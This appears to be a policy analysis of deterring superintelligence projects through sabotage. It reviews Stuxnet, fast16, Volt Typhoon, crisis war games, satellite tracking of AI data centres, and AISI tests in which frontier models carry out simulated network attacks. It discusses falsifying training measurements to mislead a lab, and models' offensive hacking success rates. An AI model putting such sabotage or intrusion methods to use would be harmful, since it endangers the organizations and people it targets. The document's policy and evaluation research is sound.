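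Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, used Stuxnet to test what he calls the Cyber Revolution thesis, that the internet favours weaker states, makes attack easier than defence and undermines deterrence because attackers stay anonymous. He concluded that cyberattacks slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. He also found that cyberweapons are so complex to make that defence is more feasible than people tend to think, and that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact.

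Two of these conclusions count against MAIM. The United States and China are much closer in strength than the United States and Iran, so sabotage may be harder between them. If states choose hidden sabotage because they fear what an open attack would provoke, then sabotage depends on deterrence that already exists. Stuxnet itself could not deter Iran while its makers were hiding it.

Stuxnet may have had some deterrent value after its discovery. According to Zero Day, Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and suspected sabotage whenever something went wrong. An AI laboratory that distrusted its own equipment might also slow down, even if no rival had access to its network.

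Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that can hack a project has less reason to bomb it. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, but it was also under heavy sanctions, so Stuxnet deserves little of the credit. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and it and Israel have since bombed Iranian nuclear sites without completely eliminating the programme. Sabotage may have postponed the bombing, but it did not replace it. In a later talk announced by the Hertie School in Berlin, Lindsay described Stuxnet as one part of two decades of covert campaigns.

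### Fast16 and false results

The malware Fast16 is probably the closest known parallel to spoiling an AI training run, because it corrupted calculations and left the machines intact. *Fast16*, an analysis by the security company Symantec, found that the malware tampered with two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. It falsified results only for simulated detonations in which the material became as dense as the uranium in an exploding nuclear weapon.

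Nobody has admitted to creating Fast16. David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that the timing and the focus on uranium point to Iran's weapons programme as the target. Zero Day reports evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally was probably responsible. Paganini (2026) also reports in *Fast16* that the United States may have developed it.

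SentinelOne, the security company that first described the fast16 malware in April 2026, presented it as about five years older than Stuxnet. The gap is smaller if measured from Stuxnet's development instead of its discovery. Fast16's developers finished the known version on 30 August 2005, when they or their allies were already planning Stuxnet. Zero Day concludes that if fast16 targeted Iran, the two were probably parts of the same campaign.

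The saboteurs had to keep their tool up to date. Symantec found code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that the saboteurs followed their target's software updates for years. They seem to have added support for one older version after a newer one, and Symantec thinks this may be because an engineer noticed something odd and went back to the older version. The saboteurs must have had a steady supply of intelligence about what was on the engineers' computers.

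They also needed people who understood nuclear weapons as well as software. Vikram Thakur of Symantec called the expertise and human effort "massive". But they did this in 2005, long before modern AI, and Stuxnet also predates it. A state with enough experts and time can therefore sabotage a scientific project without advanced AI.

It is unclear how much damage fast16 did. Albright thinks engineers would have wasted time trying to fix designs that weren't broken. Thakur notes that people still mostly trusted computers in 2005, so the engineers probably didn't suspect sabotage. Symantec is more cautious, because the few falsified values would no longer match the others, and an expert might have noticed. It still thinks the malware probably delayed work on a weapon.

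Training an AI model also produces many measurements, which engineers use to decide whether a method works. If a saboteur falsified these measurements to make a promising method look like a failure, the laboratory might abandon it. Restoring an earlier saved copy of the model, which is how Abecassis expects developers to recover from interference, would not correct the measurements.

An AI laboratory could discover the deception more easily, though. Iran's engineers apparently relied on simulation because they had no other way to test a nuclear explosion, whereas AI developers can test a finished model by giving it a task. Fast16 spread to other computers on the same network so that they would all give the same wrong answer, but a computer outside the network would have given the right one. A large AI company has computers in many places, so it could check a result on one that was not affected.

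Fast16 stayed hidden for about two decades. Its name appeared in 2017 in a leaked tool belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Someone uploaded a copy to a public malware database the same year, and a SentinelOne researcher noticed it in 2019. He tried for years to work out what it did, and succeeded only when he and a colleague used AI to analyse it. Other states can presumably do the same with suspicious code they have collected, which would shorten the time such tools stay hidden.

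The Chinese security company Antiy titled its response to the disclosure *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*. SentinelOne's long struggle with the code looks more like ordinary research, but a disclosure can have an unplanned political effect. Zero Day suggests that this one will remind Iran's engineers that no part of their programme is safe from digital sabotage, while Washington is pressing Tehran for a deal.

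### North Korean missiles

The *New York Times* reported in March 2017 that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme so that test launches would fail in their first seconds. Soon afterwards, an unusual number of missiles failed. The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, flew successfully only once in several attempts in 2016.

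This is weak evidence that the attacks worked. New missiles often fail, and North Korea was rushing its tests of the Musudan, whose engine was derived from an old Soviet design. The *Times* itself acknowledged that manufacturing errors or incompetence might explain some of the failures. In 2017, North Korea switched to missiles with a different engine, and that July it conducted its first successful tests of an intercontinental missile. The sabotage may never have achieved much, or it may have worked against one design and stopped working when the engineers changed it.

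Even the American officials in charge may not have known whether sabotage caused a North Korean missile failure, because a missile that explodes soon after launch leaves little evidence of the cause. This uncertainty weakens deterrence by denial, because a government deciding whether to continue needs some idea of how likely sabotage is to succeed. North Korea could blame bad engineering, fix what it could find and go on testing.

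### Volt Typhoon and access held in reserve

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the company and the US government say works for the Chinese state. In February 2024, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war with the United States. China denies this.

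No disruption is publicly known. The American response was also restrained. The agencies published warnings and technical advice, and the Justice Department announced that it had used a court order to remove the group's malware from hundreds of small office and home routers.

This case is the closest to the standing access that a sabotage threat against AI projects would need. It also shows how a government decides what an intruder wants. The agencies reasoned that the group's targets did not fit ordinary espionage, since a water utility has few secrets worth stealing. An AI laboratory has many, so the choice of target would not reveal whether an intruder there was a spy, a saboteur or both.

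*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article about a possible crisis between the United States and China, notes that a state that mistook spying for preparations for an attack might strike first with cyber or conventional attacks. The American government had time to study Volt Typhoon in peacetime, but it would have much less if it found an intruder while a laboratory was close to a recursion.

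### Surveys and crisis games

Governments rarely face this kind of decision and usually make it in secret, so researchers have presented fictional crises to war game players and survey respondents. The researchers are mainly interested in escalation. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020), following Morgan and colleagues, define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold one of the participants considers significant.

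Most of this research has found little escalation. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, describes crisis games in which players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and use diplomacy. In a related survey of 800 people recruited online, about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18% preferred to escalate in cyberspace. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations can give leaders a way out of a crisis that stops short of military force.

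Part of the explanation may be that people judge a cyberattack more leniently than a bomb that does the same harm. Schneider (2018) presented the design of an experiment on the American public with nine scenarios of an attack on a US power plant. The scenarios varied the type of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the harm it did, such as economic damage or deaths. In the study she published with Sarah Kreps in 2019, respondents were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack, even when its harm was comparable. In *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, Marks (2019) summarized two studies from that year and reported that the American public might press its leaders to keep cyber conflict under control.

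People are also more willing to launch cyberattacks than conventional strikes. In a survey experiment by the Oxford political scientist Sukin, Americans judged hypothetical military strikes that varied in weapon type, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. Civilian deaths mattered most, but respondents still preferred cyberattacks when everything else was equal.

This partly supports MAIM, since it suggests that a state could sabotage an AI project without starting a war. But the evidence comes mostly from weak attacks. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that scholars attribute the lack of escalation to the fact that most cyberattacks do too little damage to make a crisis worse. An attack that erased a rival's lead in superintelligence would be much more serious. The mild attacks in this research would probably not stop an AI project, and there is much less evidence about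 the effects of an attack that would.

Survey respondents also know that nothing will happen to them. Because the researcher varies one feature of an attack at a time, surveys can show which features change people's opinions, but they cannot show what a president would do after intelligence agencies report that a rival has ruined a training run worth billions of dollars.

To deter, an attack must also be understood by its target. Schneider reported no evidence from war games that cyber operations are effective signals, partly because people have trouble linking an action to its effect. Hendrycks and Khoja want a mild early attack to show a developer where the red line is. If Schneider's finding holds, it undermines one of their answers to the problem of vague red lines.

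### A secret weapon against a nuclear arsenal

The most detailed test of how people behave with a secret cyber capability is the war game in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Its 580 players formed 115 teams at universities, military colleges and other institutions in several countries. About 71% were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had seized one of its regions. In a second, more severe scenario, the neighbour invaded, put its nuclear forces on the move and considered using them first.

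The organizers randomly assigned each team an "exploit", a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit was a hidden way into the enemy's nuclear command system that would probably stop the enemy from launching, though nobody knew for how long. The organizers told teams with the vulnerability that the enemy had the same kind of access to their own system. The teams then wrote a plan for each scenario, with no opponent responding to their moves.

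| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Used the exploit, milder crisis | Used the exploit, severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as often as exploit-only teams | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None given | None given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None given | None given | 0% |

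Many scholars had feared that a state would strike first if it thought an enemy could disable its nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues found little sign of this. Players who had a vulnerability but no exploit often said it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted that the weapons would work. The teams that took risks were those with an exploit, and no team without one used nuclear weapons in either scenario.

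The exploit also led teams to plan other kinds of attack. In the severe crisis, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 planned to use the exploit alone, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four planned attacks without it. Players seem to have thought a hidden cyberattack was less provocative than an open attack, and then used it to make open attacks look feasible.

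The players were also overconfident. The organizers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same cautious words, yet players tended to trust their own exploit more than they feared the enemy's. A little over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the severe crisis.

MAIM assumes that both sides can sabotage each other, so the most relevant teams are those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. In the milder crisis, knowing that the enemy could use an exploit against them too seems to have held some of these teams back. In the severe crisis it made no such difference, and 92% used the exploit, some because they wanted to disable the enemy before it disabled them. A state that believed its rival was weeks from superintelligence would be in a situation much more like the severe crisis.

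Teams also tried to protect themselves in ways that caused new dangers. Some planned to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the decision, so that they could still retaliate if their command system was attacked. Similarly, an AI laboratory afraid of spies and saboteurs among its staff could hand more of its research to AI systems so that fewer people needed access, but this would move it towards the recursion that its rivals most fear.

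The groups averaged about 29 teams, so the difference between 21% and 11% using nuclear weapons is only roughly three teams. The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is more reliable, because no team without one used nuclear weapons. Teams also had no opponent, so those that meant their exploit as a warning never learned whether an enemy would have understood it.

Schneider and colleagues also deliberately gave players an unrealistically good weapon, because if even that had changed nothing, they could have concluded that weaker ones wouldn't either. They acknowledge that such an exploit is unlikely unless a state has a highly centralized command system with few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* builds on this point, arguing that the feasibility of an attack depends on the network's structure. Centralized systems are efficient but can tempt an enemy to escalate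 deliberately, while complex and entangled ones are more likely to cause accidental escalation.

If a developer trains a model in a single enormous data centre, a rival might believe one attack could end the project. Spreading the work across commercial data centres would remove that single target, but an attack might then hit customers who had nothing to do with the project.

### Exercises about an AI race

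In his MIRI essay, Abecassis reports on two tabletop exercises that simulated an AI race directly, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Participants in such exercises play the roles of decision-makers. He writes that the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides somewhat, but both kept going. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

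He calls this a limited sample and doesn't say how many games or players it included. The result also depends on the organizers' estimate of how much a cyberattack slows a frontier AI project, which nobody has measured. With a larger estimate, sabotage might work in some games. The exercises can still show which options people choose, and these players apparently treated sabotage as a normal part of the race.

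Abecassis calls the resulting dynamic stable, but stability alone doesn't make it a success for MAIM. If sabotage slows both sides equally, the leader still arrives first, only later. The extra time might be valuable if developers used it to make their systems safer. Neither country has given up its project, though, and each has good reason to keep improving its spies and hackers.

### Whether the tools kept to their first purpose

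Both Iranian operations used highly specialized tools, but only Stuxnet is known to have escaped. It spread to computers outside Natanz and made some of them crash, which led to its discovery. It caused no known physical damage there, because its destructive code was designed to act only on a particular arrangement of centrifuges. Symantec found that fast16's makers had built it to spread only within its target's network. It would also have been almost useless to a thief for any purpose other than sabotaging nuclear simulations.

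The NSA's EternalBlue was much more useful to others. It exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows, which runs on computers almost everywhere, and the agency reportedly used it for years to gather intelligence. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of the agency's tools in the same theft that exposed fast16's name, and it published EternalBlue in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

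In May 2017, WannaCry, a worm built with the American spying tool EternalBlue, locked up computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea, whose missiles the United States had reportedly been trying to sabotage. In June, an attack called NotPetya used the same tool, first hitting Ukraine and then spreading to companies around the world. The two governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Both attacks came within three months of EternalBlue's publication, and together they caused far more disruption than Stuxnet.

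The capability therefore spread beyond its first purpose, although a specialized tool was much less useful to a thief than a general one. A state that wants to threaten AI projects has to choose between these two kinds of tool. It would have to keep adapting specialized tools to each laboratory, as fast16's makers did for each version of the simulation software. An AI system that could find its own way into unfamiliar networks would save much of that work, but a thief could use it against anyone. Microsoft could fix the weakness behind EternalBlue with a software update, but no single update would stop a stolen AI system that could look for another weakness.

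## What intelligence services can learn about a rival's AI project

The makers of Stuxnet and fast16 knew their targets in detail, and anyone who wanted to sabotage an AI project would need similar knowledge. A state would need to learn where the rival's computing power is, what the developer is training, whether AI systems have taken over the research, and how much time is left to act. If it can learn these things through older methods of spying, it has little reason to build advanced AI for intelligence work.

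| What the state must find out | Most useful sources | How certain the answer could be |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computing power is | Satellite images, building permits, power use, chip purchases | High for large sites in the open, low for small or hidden ones |
| What the developer is training | Published models, customer records, insiders, stolen files | Fairly high after a release, low before it |
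| Whether AI systems do the research alone | Insiders, intercepted messages, access to internal networks | Low without a source inside the laboratory |
| How long remains to act | All of these, plus a forecast of how fast a recursion would go | Low, perhaps even for the developer |

### Locating and measuring data centres

AI chips give off so much heat that a large data centre is hard to disguise as a warehouse. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, describes in its *Methodology* how it finds and measures such sites from public evidence. Its researchers first learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and their own earlier work. They then read any building permits they can find and search commercial satellite images for the cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation that distinguish a data centre from a factory. They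 count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers draw, and from that how many chips the site could hold.

They expect 80% of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so when they estimate 100 megawatts, the true figure is usually between about 70 and 140. Where they could check the cooling model against another figure, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. But they had adjusted the model to fit some of those figures, so it may do worse on unfamiliar sites. They once calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

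The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia through seven high-resolution satellite images. The researchers dated the start of land clearing to October 2023 and judged that the first building was operational in June 2025, partly because spinning fans left coloured blurs in the images. In March 2026, they doubted that another building was fully working, because a crane stood over it and no water vapour rose from its cooling towers. By May, they had seen moving fans and parked cars. In August, they estimated the campus's capacity at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists this as 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

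If a private organization can do this with commercial images, an intelligence agency with its own satellites should do at least as well against large sites. Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. In late 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably not secret, since the researchers focus on large, recent sites and most of the sites they list are American. They also warn that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share.

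Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Sales records help fill the gap. In the Epoch AI data they used, researchers could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the company that owned them. Hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, had no known owner. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be.

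A determined state could also hide a large site. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and some aircraft carrier reactors can generate that much, so a project might not need the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a training run of this size on the seabed, which is technically feasible, but few states would choose it because the chips need so much hands-on maintenance. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China already has an underwater AI computing centre off Hainan, which supports assistants built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mines are easier to work in than the seabed, and an ordinary industrial building is easiest because deliveries and staff attract no attention.

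The people who supply a data centre know about it even if it is hidden from satellites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking at the suppliers of the many specialized components that data centres use besides chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) names cooling technicians, hardware vendors and smugglers as other possible sources. It also expects whistleblowers, but it assumes that concern about AI is already widespread. Fewer people might come forward in a bitter national rivalry.

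### What the chips are doing

Satellite images of a data centre don't show which company is using the chips or for what. Even in the United States, Epoch AI often cannot tell who rents a site, because AI developers and cloud companies keep many of their agreements secret. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers.

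Published models are the best evidence about what a developer can do. Chinese companies release many of theirs for anyone to download, so American analysts can test them directly. But a release shows only what the developer had finished some time earlier and was willing to share. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said in May 2025 that he assumes China's best AI is "behind the curtain", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

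In an AI Frontiers commentary on MAIM's observability problem, Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM's supporters pay too much attention to chips, computing power and data centres. New algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much, and satellite images show none of them. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost much less to develop than comparable American models. He cites a report that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Their surprise is weak evidence of what the agencies knew, since there may have been a warning that officials did not read. Still, a project that tried to hide would be harder to follow than DeepSeek, which did not.

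Public American assessments of Chinese AI differ. In its March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, the US intelligence community judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, but a government's ambitions are easier to establish than a laboratory's progress. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), from the private intelligence firm Strider and SCSP, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, projected more than 750 exaflops of Chinese computing capacity, well above official targets. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says that Chinese laboratories lack computing power and have kept close to American ones by exploiting loopholes in export controls and copying the behaviour of American models on a large scale.

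These accounts can all be true, because projected capacity differs from working chips, and a copied model may not show how far a laboratory could get alone. An analyst who relied on the projected total would see a surge in capacity, while one who compared the largest working sites would see a wide American lead. The accounts also come from interested parties, since Strider sells intelligence and Anthropic competes with the laboratories it describes.

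### Whether machines have taken over the research

MAIM's main red line is the hardest thing to see from outside, because a data centre running thousands of automated researchers would draw power and give off heat much like one answering customers' questions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past covert weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a noticeable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

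A halt in publication can sometimes be a clue to a secret project. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. This clue would be less useful for detecting secret AI projects, because AI laboratories already keep much of their research private for commercial reasons.

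In his MIRI essay, Abecassis adds that a developer could approach a recursion in small steps, none of which would justify a response, a tactic military strategists call "salami slicing". A laboratory might let its models write code, then run experiments, then choose which experiments to run, while requiring slightly less human approval each month. A spy who read the laboratory's messages would find staff disagreeing about how much the models contributed. Abecassis notes that a foreign government would have to interpret these opinions from a distance.

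Hendrycks takes the opposite view. Abecassis quotes him as saying that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible". There is some support for his claim, because an organization that had completely automated its research would have trouble hiding this from its own staff, and someone inside could probably tell when the process was complete. It would still be hard to identify the month in which a rival should have acted.

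MAIM's supporters also argue that it is easy to get a source inside an AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues count on the "relative ease" of cyber espionage against these projects, and the public record on American laboratories partly supports them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how to secure a national project, drawing on more than 100 interviews with specialists, including former government hackers. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the report warns that existing weaknesses could doom such a project from the start.

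In March 2024, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. Prosecutors said he had copied files for about a year. In July 2024, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions. Company executives thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A state agency could presumably have gained the same access.

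All of this evidence concerns American laboratories, but the argument for MAIM depends on both sides being able to see into each other's AI projects. Arnold thinks that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on watching its own people. Infiltrating them may still be possible. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed that the NSA had entered the network at Huawei's headquarters and read executives' emails.

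A state that gains access to a rival's project for monitoring can also use it for theft. Arnold thinks such theft would raise tensions and could speed up the spying state's own programme. A state that broke into a laboratory to check for a recursion would probably find the research methods as well. Its own scientists would want those methods, and the victim would have to assume that the scientists had received them.

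### How much warning there would be

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability depends on whether states can detect and respond to a dangerous project before it can "break out", meaning advance in secret beyond the permitted level. Suppose a recursion takes six months to produce something decisive. If a rival needs two months to notice, one to decide and one to carry out sabotage, it has two months to spare. If the recursion takes six weeks, it ends while the rival is still gathering evidence. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the dispute over how fast a recursion would be matters more than small improvements in spying.

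A recursion lasting months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe, would leave time to act. Arnold doubts that espionage and verification could keep up with the fastest scenarios, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff" of minutes, hours or days. Nobody has observed a recursion, so each side relies on forecasts.

How much warning rivals get also depends on the kind of computing a dangerous advance requires. If it needs a large new training run, rivals would see the data centre going up a year or more ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the concern that a developer might need only a small amount of further training on a model it already has. Satellite images would then show nothing unusual.

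### Misjudged weapons programmes

Intelligence services have both missed secret weapons programmes and reported ones that did not exist. American agencies made the second mistake in October 2002, when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Analysts had treated Iraq's evasiveness as a sign of guilt and had concluded that aluminium tubes meant for rockets were centrifuge parts. They had also relied on an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile weapons laboratories. In Britain, the Butler review of 2004 found that the government's public dossier had gone as far as the available intelligence allowed.

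Intelligence services have many chances to repeat the mistake with the tubes when they assess a rival's AI project, because the same chips serve dangerous and ordinary purposes. Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips only to build a national cloud computing service, while Washington mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and prepares to sabotage it.

The same agencies had earlier underestimated Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that its nuclear programme was much larger than Western governments had believed. In 1998, India surprised the United States by testing nuclear weapons. American officials had confronted India with satellite pictures of its test site in 1995, and India probably learned from this what to hide. A state that accused a rival of starting a recursion would have to show some of its evidence, and might lose the source as a result.

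Rivals may also lie. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to understate its progress, perhaps with propaganda that AI helps to design. A state can overstate its capabilities too. Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think that Iraq might still have banned weapons, and American analysts also believed it.

### What AI adds to the analysts' work

Intelligence agencies collect far more than people can read. AI can transcribe recorded speech, translate it, rank messages by likely relevance, and compare satellite images to find new buildings. This mostly helps by reducing how much analysts have to review. Suppose that ten of a million intercepted messages concern a rival's automated research. A program that catches 90% of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others would pass on nine relevant messages and about 10,000 irrelevant ones. Analysts would have about a hundredth as much to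 read, but they would still have to identify the nine relevant messages. The program also cannot find messages that were never intercepted.

Public tests of these skills on real intelligence work are scarce, because agencies don't publish their data. *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), a distant proxy, tested language models on writing situation reports for peacebuilding. Two experts gave reports by a GPT model 62% of the possible points for relevance and completeness, and reports by a LLaMA model 64%. But when they chose between the two, they preferred the GPT reports 76% of the time. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, and the models are now old. The experiment shows that such systems could write an incomplete but usable draft, but it doesn't measure whether they would help an analyst notice a hidden programme.

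AI's gains in translation are better tested. In 2022, researchers at Meta reported that a single model covering 200 languages raised a standard score for translation quality by 44% on average over the best earlier systems. A state watching Chinese laboratories gains less than that figure suggests, because programs already translated Chinese fairly well and American agencies employ people who read it.

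Advanced AI seems almost unnecessary for locating data centres. Epoch AI uses language models to search for permits and company statements, but its researchers often examine the images themselves, and it estimates cooling with an ordinary statistical model. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, lists the research firm SemiAnalysis among those already tracking sites this way. Analysts would need more help with the question about recursion, where the evidence would be thousands of pages of technical discussion in a foreign language. A model that understood AI research could read all of them and explain which experiments machines had taken over from people. An agency would want one of the best available models for this work.

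AI may therefore help with this kind of spying without being necessary for it, because the gap in the evidence comes mostly from a lack of access. A better argument for using advanced AI in espionage would be its ability to break into networks.

### Tools that also find targets

Much of this technology would also serve ordinary warfare. Software that spots a new cooling tower is similar to software that spots a missile launcher, and a bomber crew could use the same data centre coordinates as an analyst. Programs that work out from intercepted calls who leads a research team could also help someone kill its members. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 with programs that pick out objects in drone video, and American officials said in 2024 that it had helped to identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

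The amount of overlap depends on the task. A formula that converts fan sizes into megawatts has almost no battlefield use, while translation and message sorting are useful against any adversary. Armed forces therefore have reason to buy translation and sorting tools with or without a plan to deter superintelligence, and MAIM would direct existing tools at a new subject more than it would create demand for them. The exception is a highly capable AI system for reading technical material, which an agency might want mainly to follow AI research.

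### Calm or an early strike

Better intelligence could prevent a mistaken attack, but it could also make a state confident enough to attack. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to avoid this by letting states see more of each other's projects.

A simple calculation with invented figures helps separate the two effects. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun a recursion, and an agency would raise the alarm in 90% of real cases. Its false alarm rate is 10% with weaker intelligence and 2% with better intelligence.

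| | Weaker intelligence | Better intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agency raises an alarm | 14% | 6.4% |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 32% | 70% |
| Chance of an alarm about a harmless project | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Chance of a recursion when there is no alarm | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Suppose next that leaders attack only when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds some threshold, which depends on how much they fear a war and how much they fear the rival's success. Leaders with a threshold of 20% would attack after an alarm whether their intelligence was weaker or better, but better intelligence would cut the chance of a mistaken attack from 9.5% to 1.9%. Leaders with a threshold of 50% would wait if their intelligence was weaker and attack if it was better, because they would then have less doubt that the alarm was real.

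MAIM's supporters could accept the second result, since they want rivals to expect an attack on a real recursion. But the calculation assumes a red line whose crossing an alarm can detect. If a developer approaches a recursion in small steps, the agency has to decide what counts as one, and better information about each step may only start that argument earlier.

The Cold War provides one example of improved intelligence about a rival. In the late 1950s, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, they estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. The new estimate eased fears in Washington. In October, the Kennedy administration announced how far ahead the United States was, and some historians think this helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the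 following year.

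## Tests of what AI adds to offensive hacking

Advanced AI would help the analysts who follow a rival's laboratories, but they could do much of that work without it. Hacking may depend more on advanced AI. AI's contribution to hacking is also easier to study, because researchers can build a network, have a model attack it and see how far the model gets. Most of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023.

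### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In a "capture the flag" challenge, a model has to find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and use it to retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed them 73% of the time. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, and an attacker in a real network has to combine dozens of steps.

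To test this, AISI uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A run stops at 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of that size costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

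Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier AISI count of two in ten for GPT-5.5. The later Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system in which the April version had got stuck among the ordinary computers.

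| Model | Range | Runs finished | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version, May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

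Ten runs give only a rough idea of a model's skill. The last column shows 95% confidence intervals calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. A saboteur making five independent attempts would have a 44% chance of at least one success at the low end and a 99% chance at the high end. The results also don't prove that the later Mythos was better at The Last Ones than the April version, because two equally skilled models could produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

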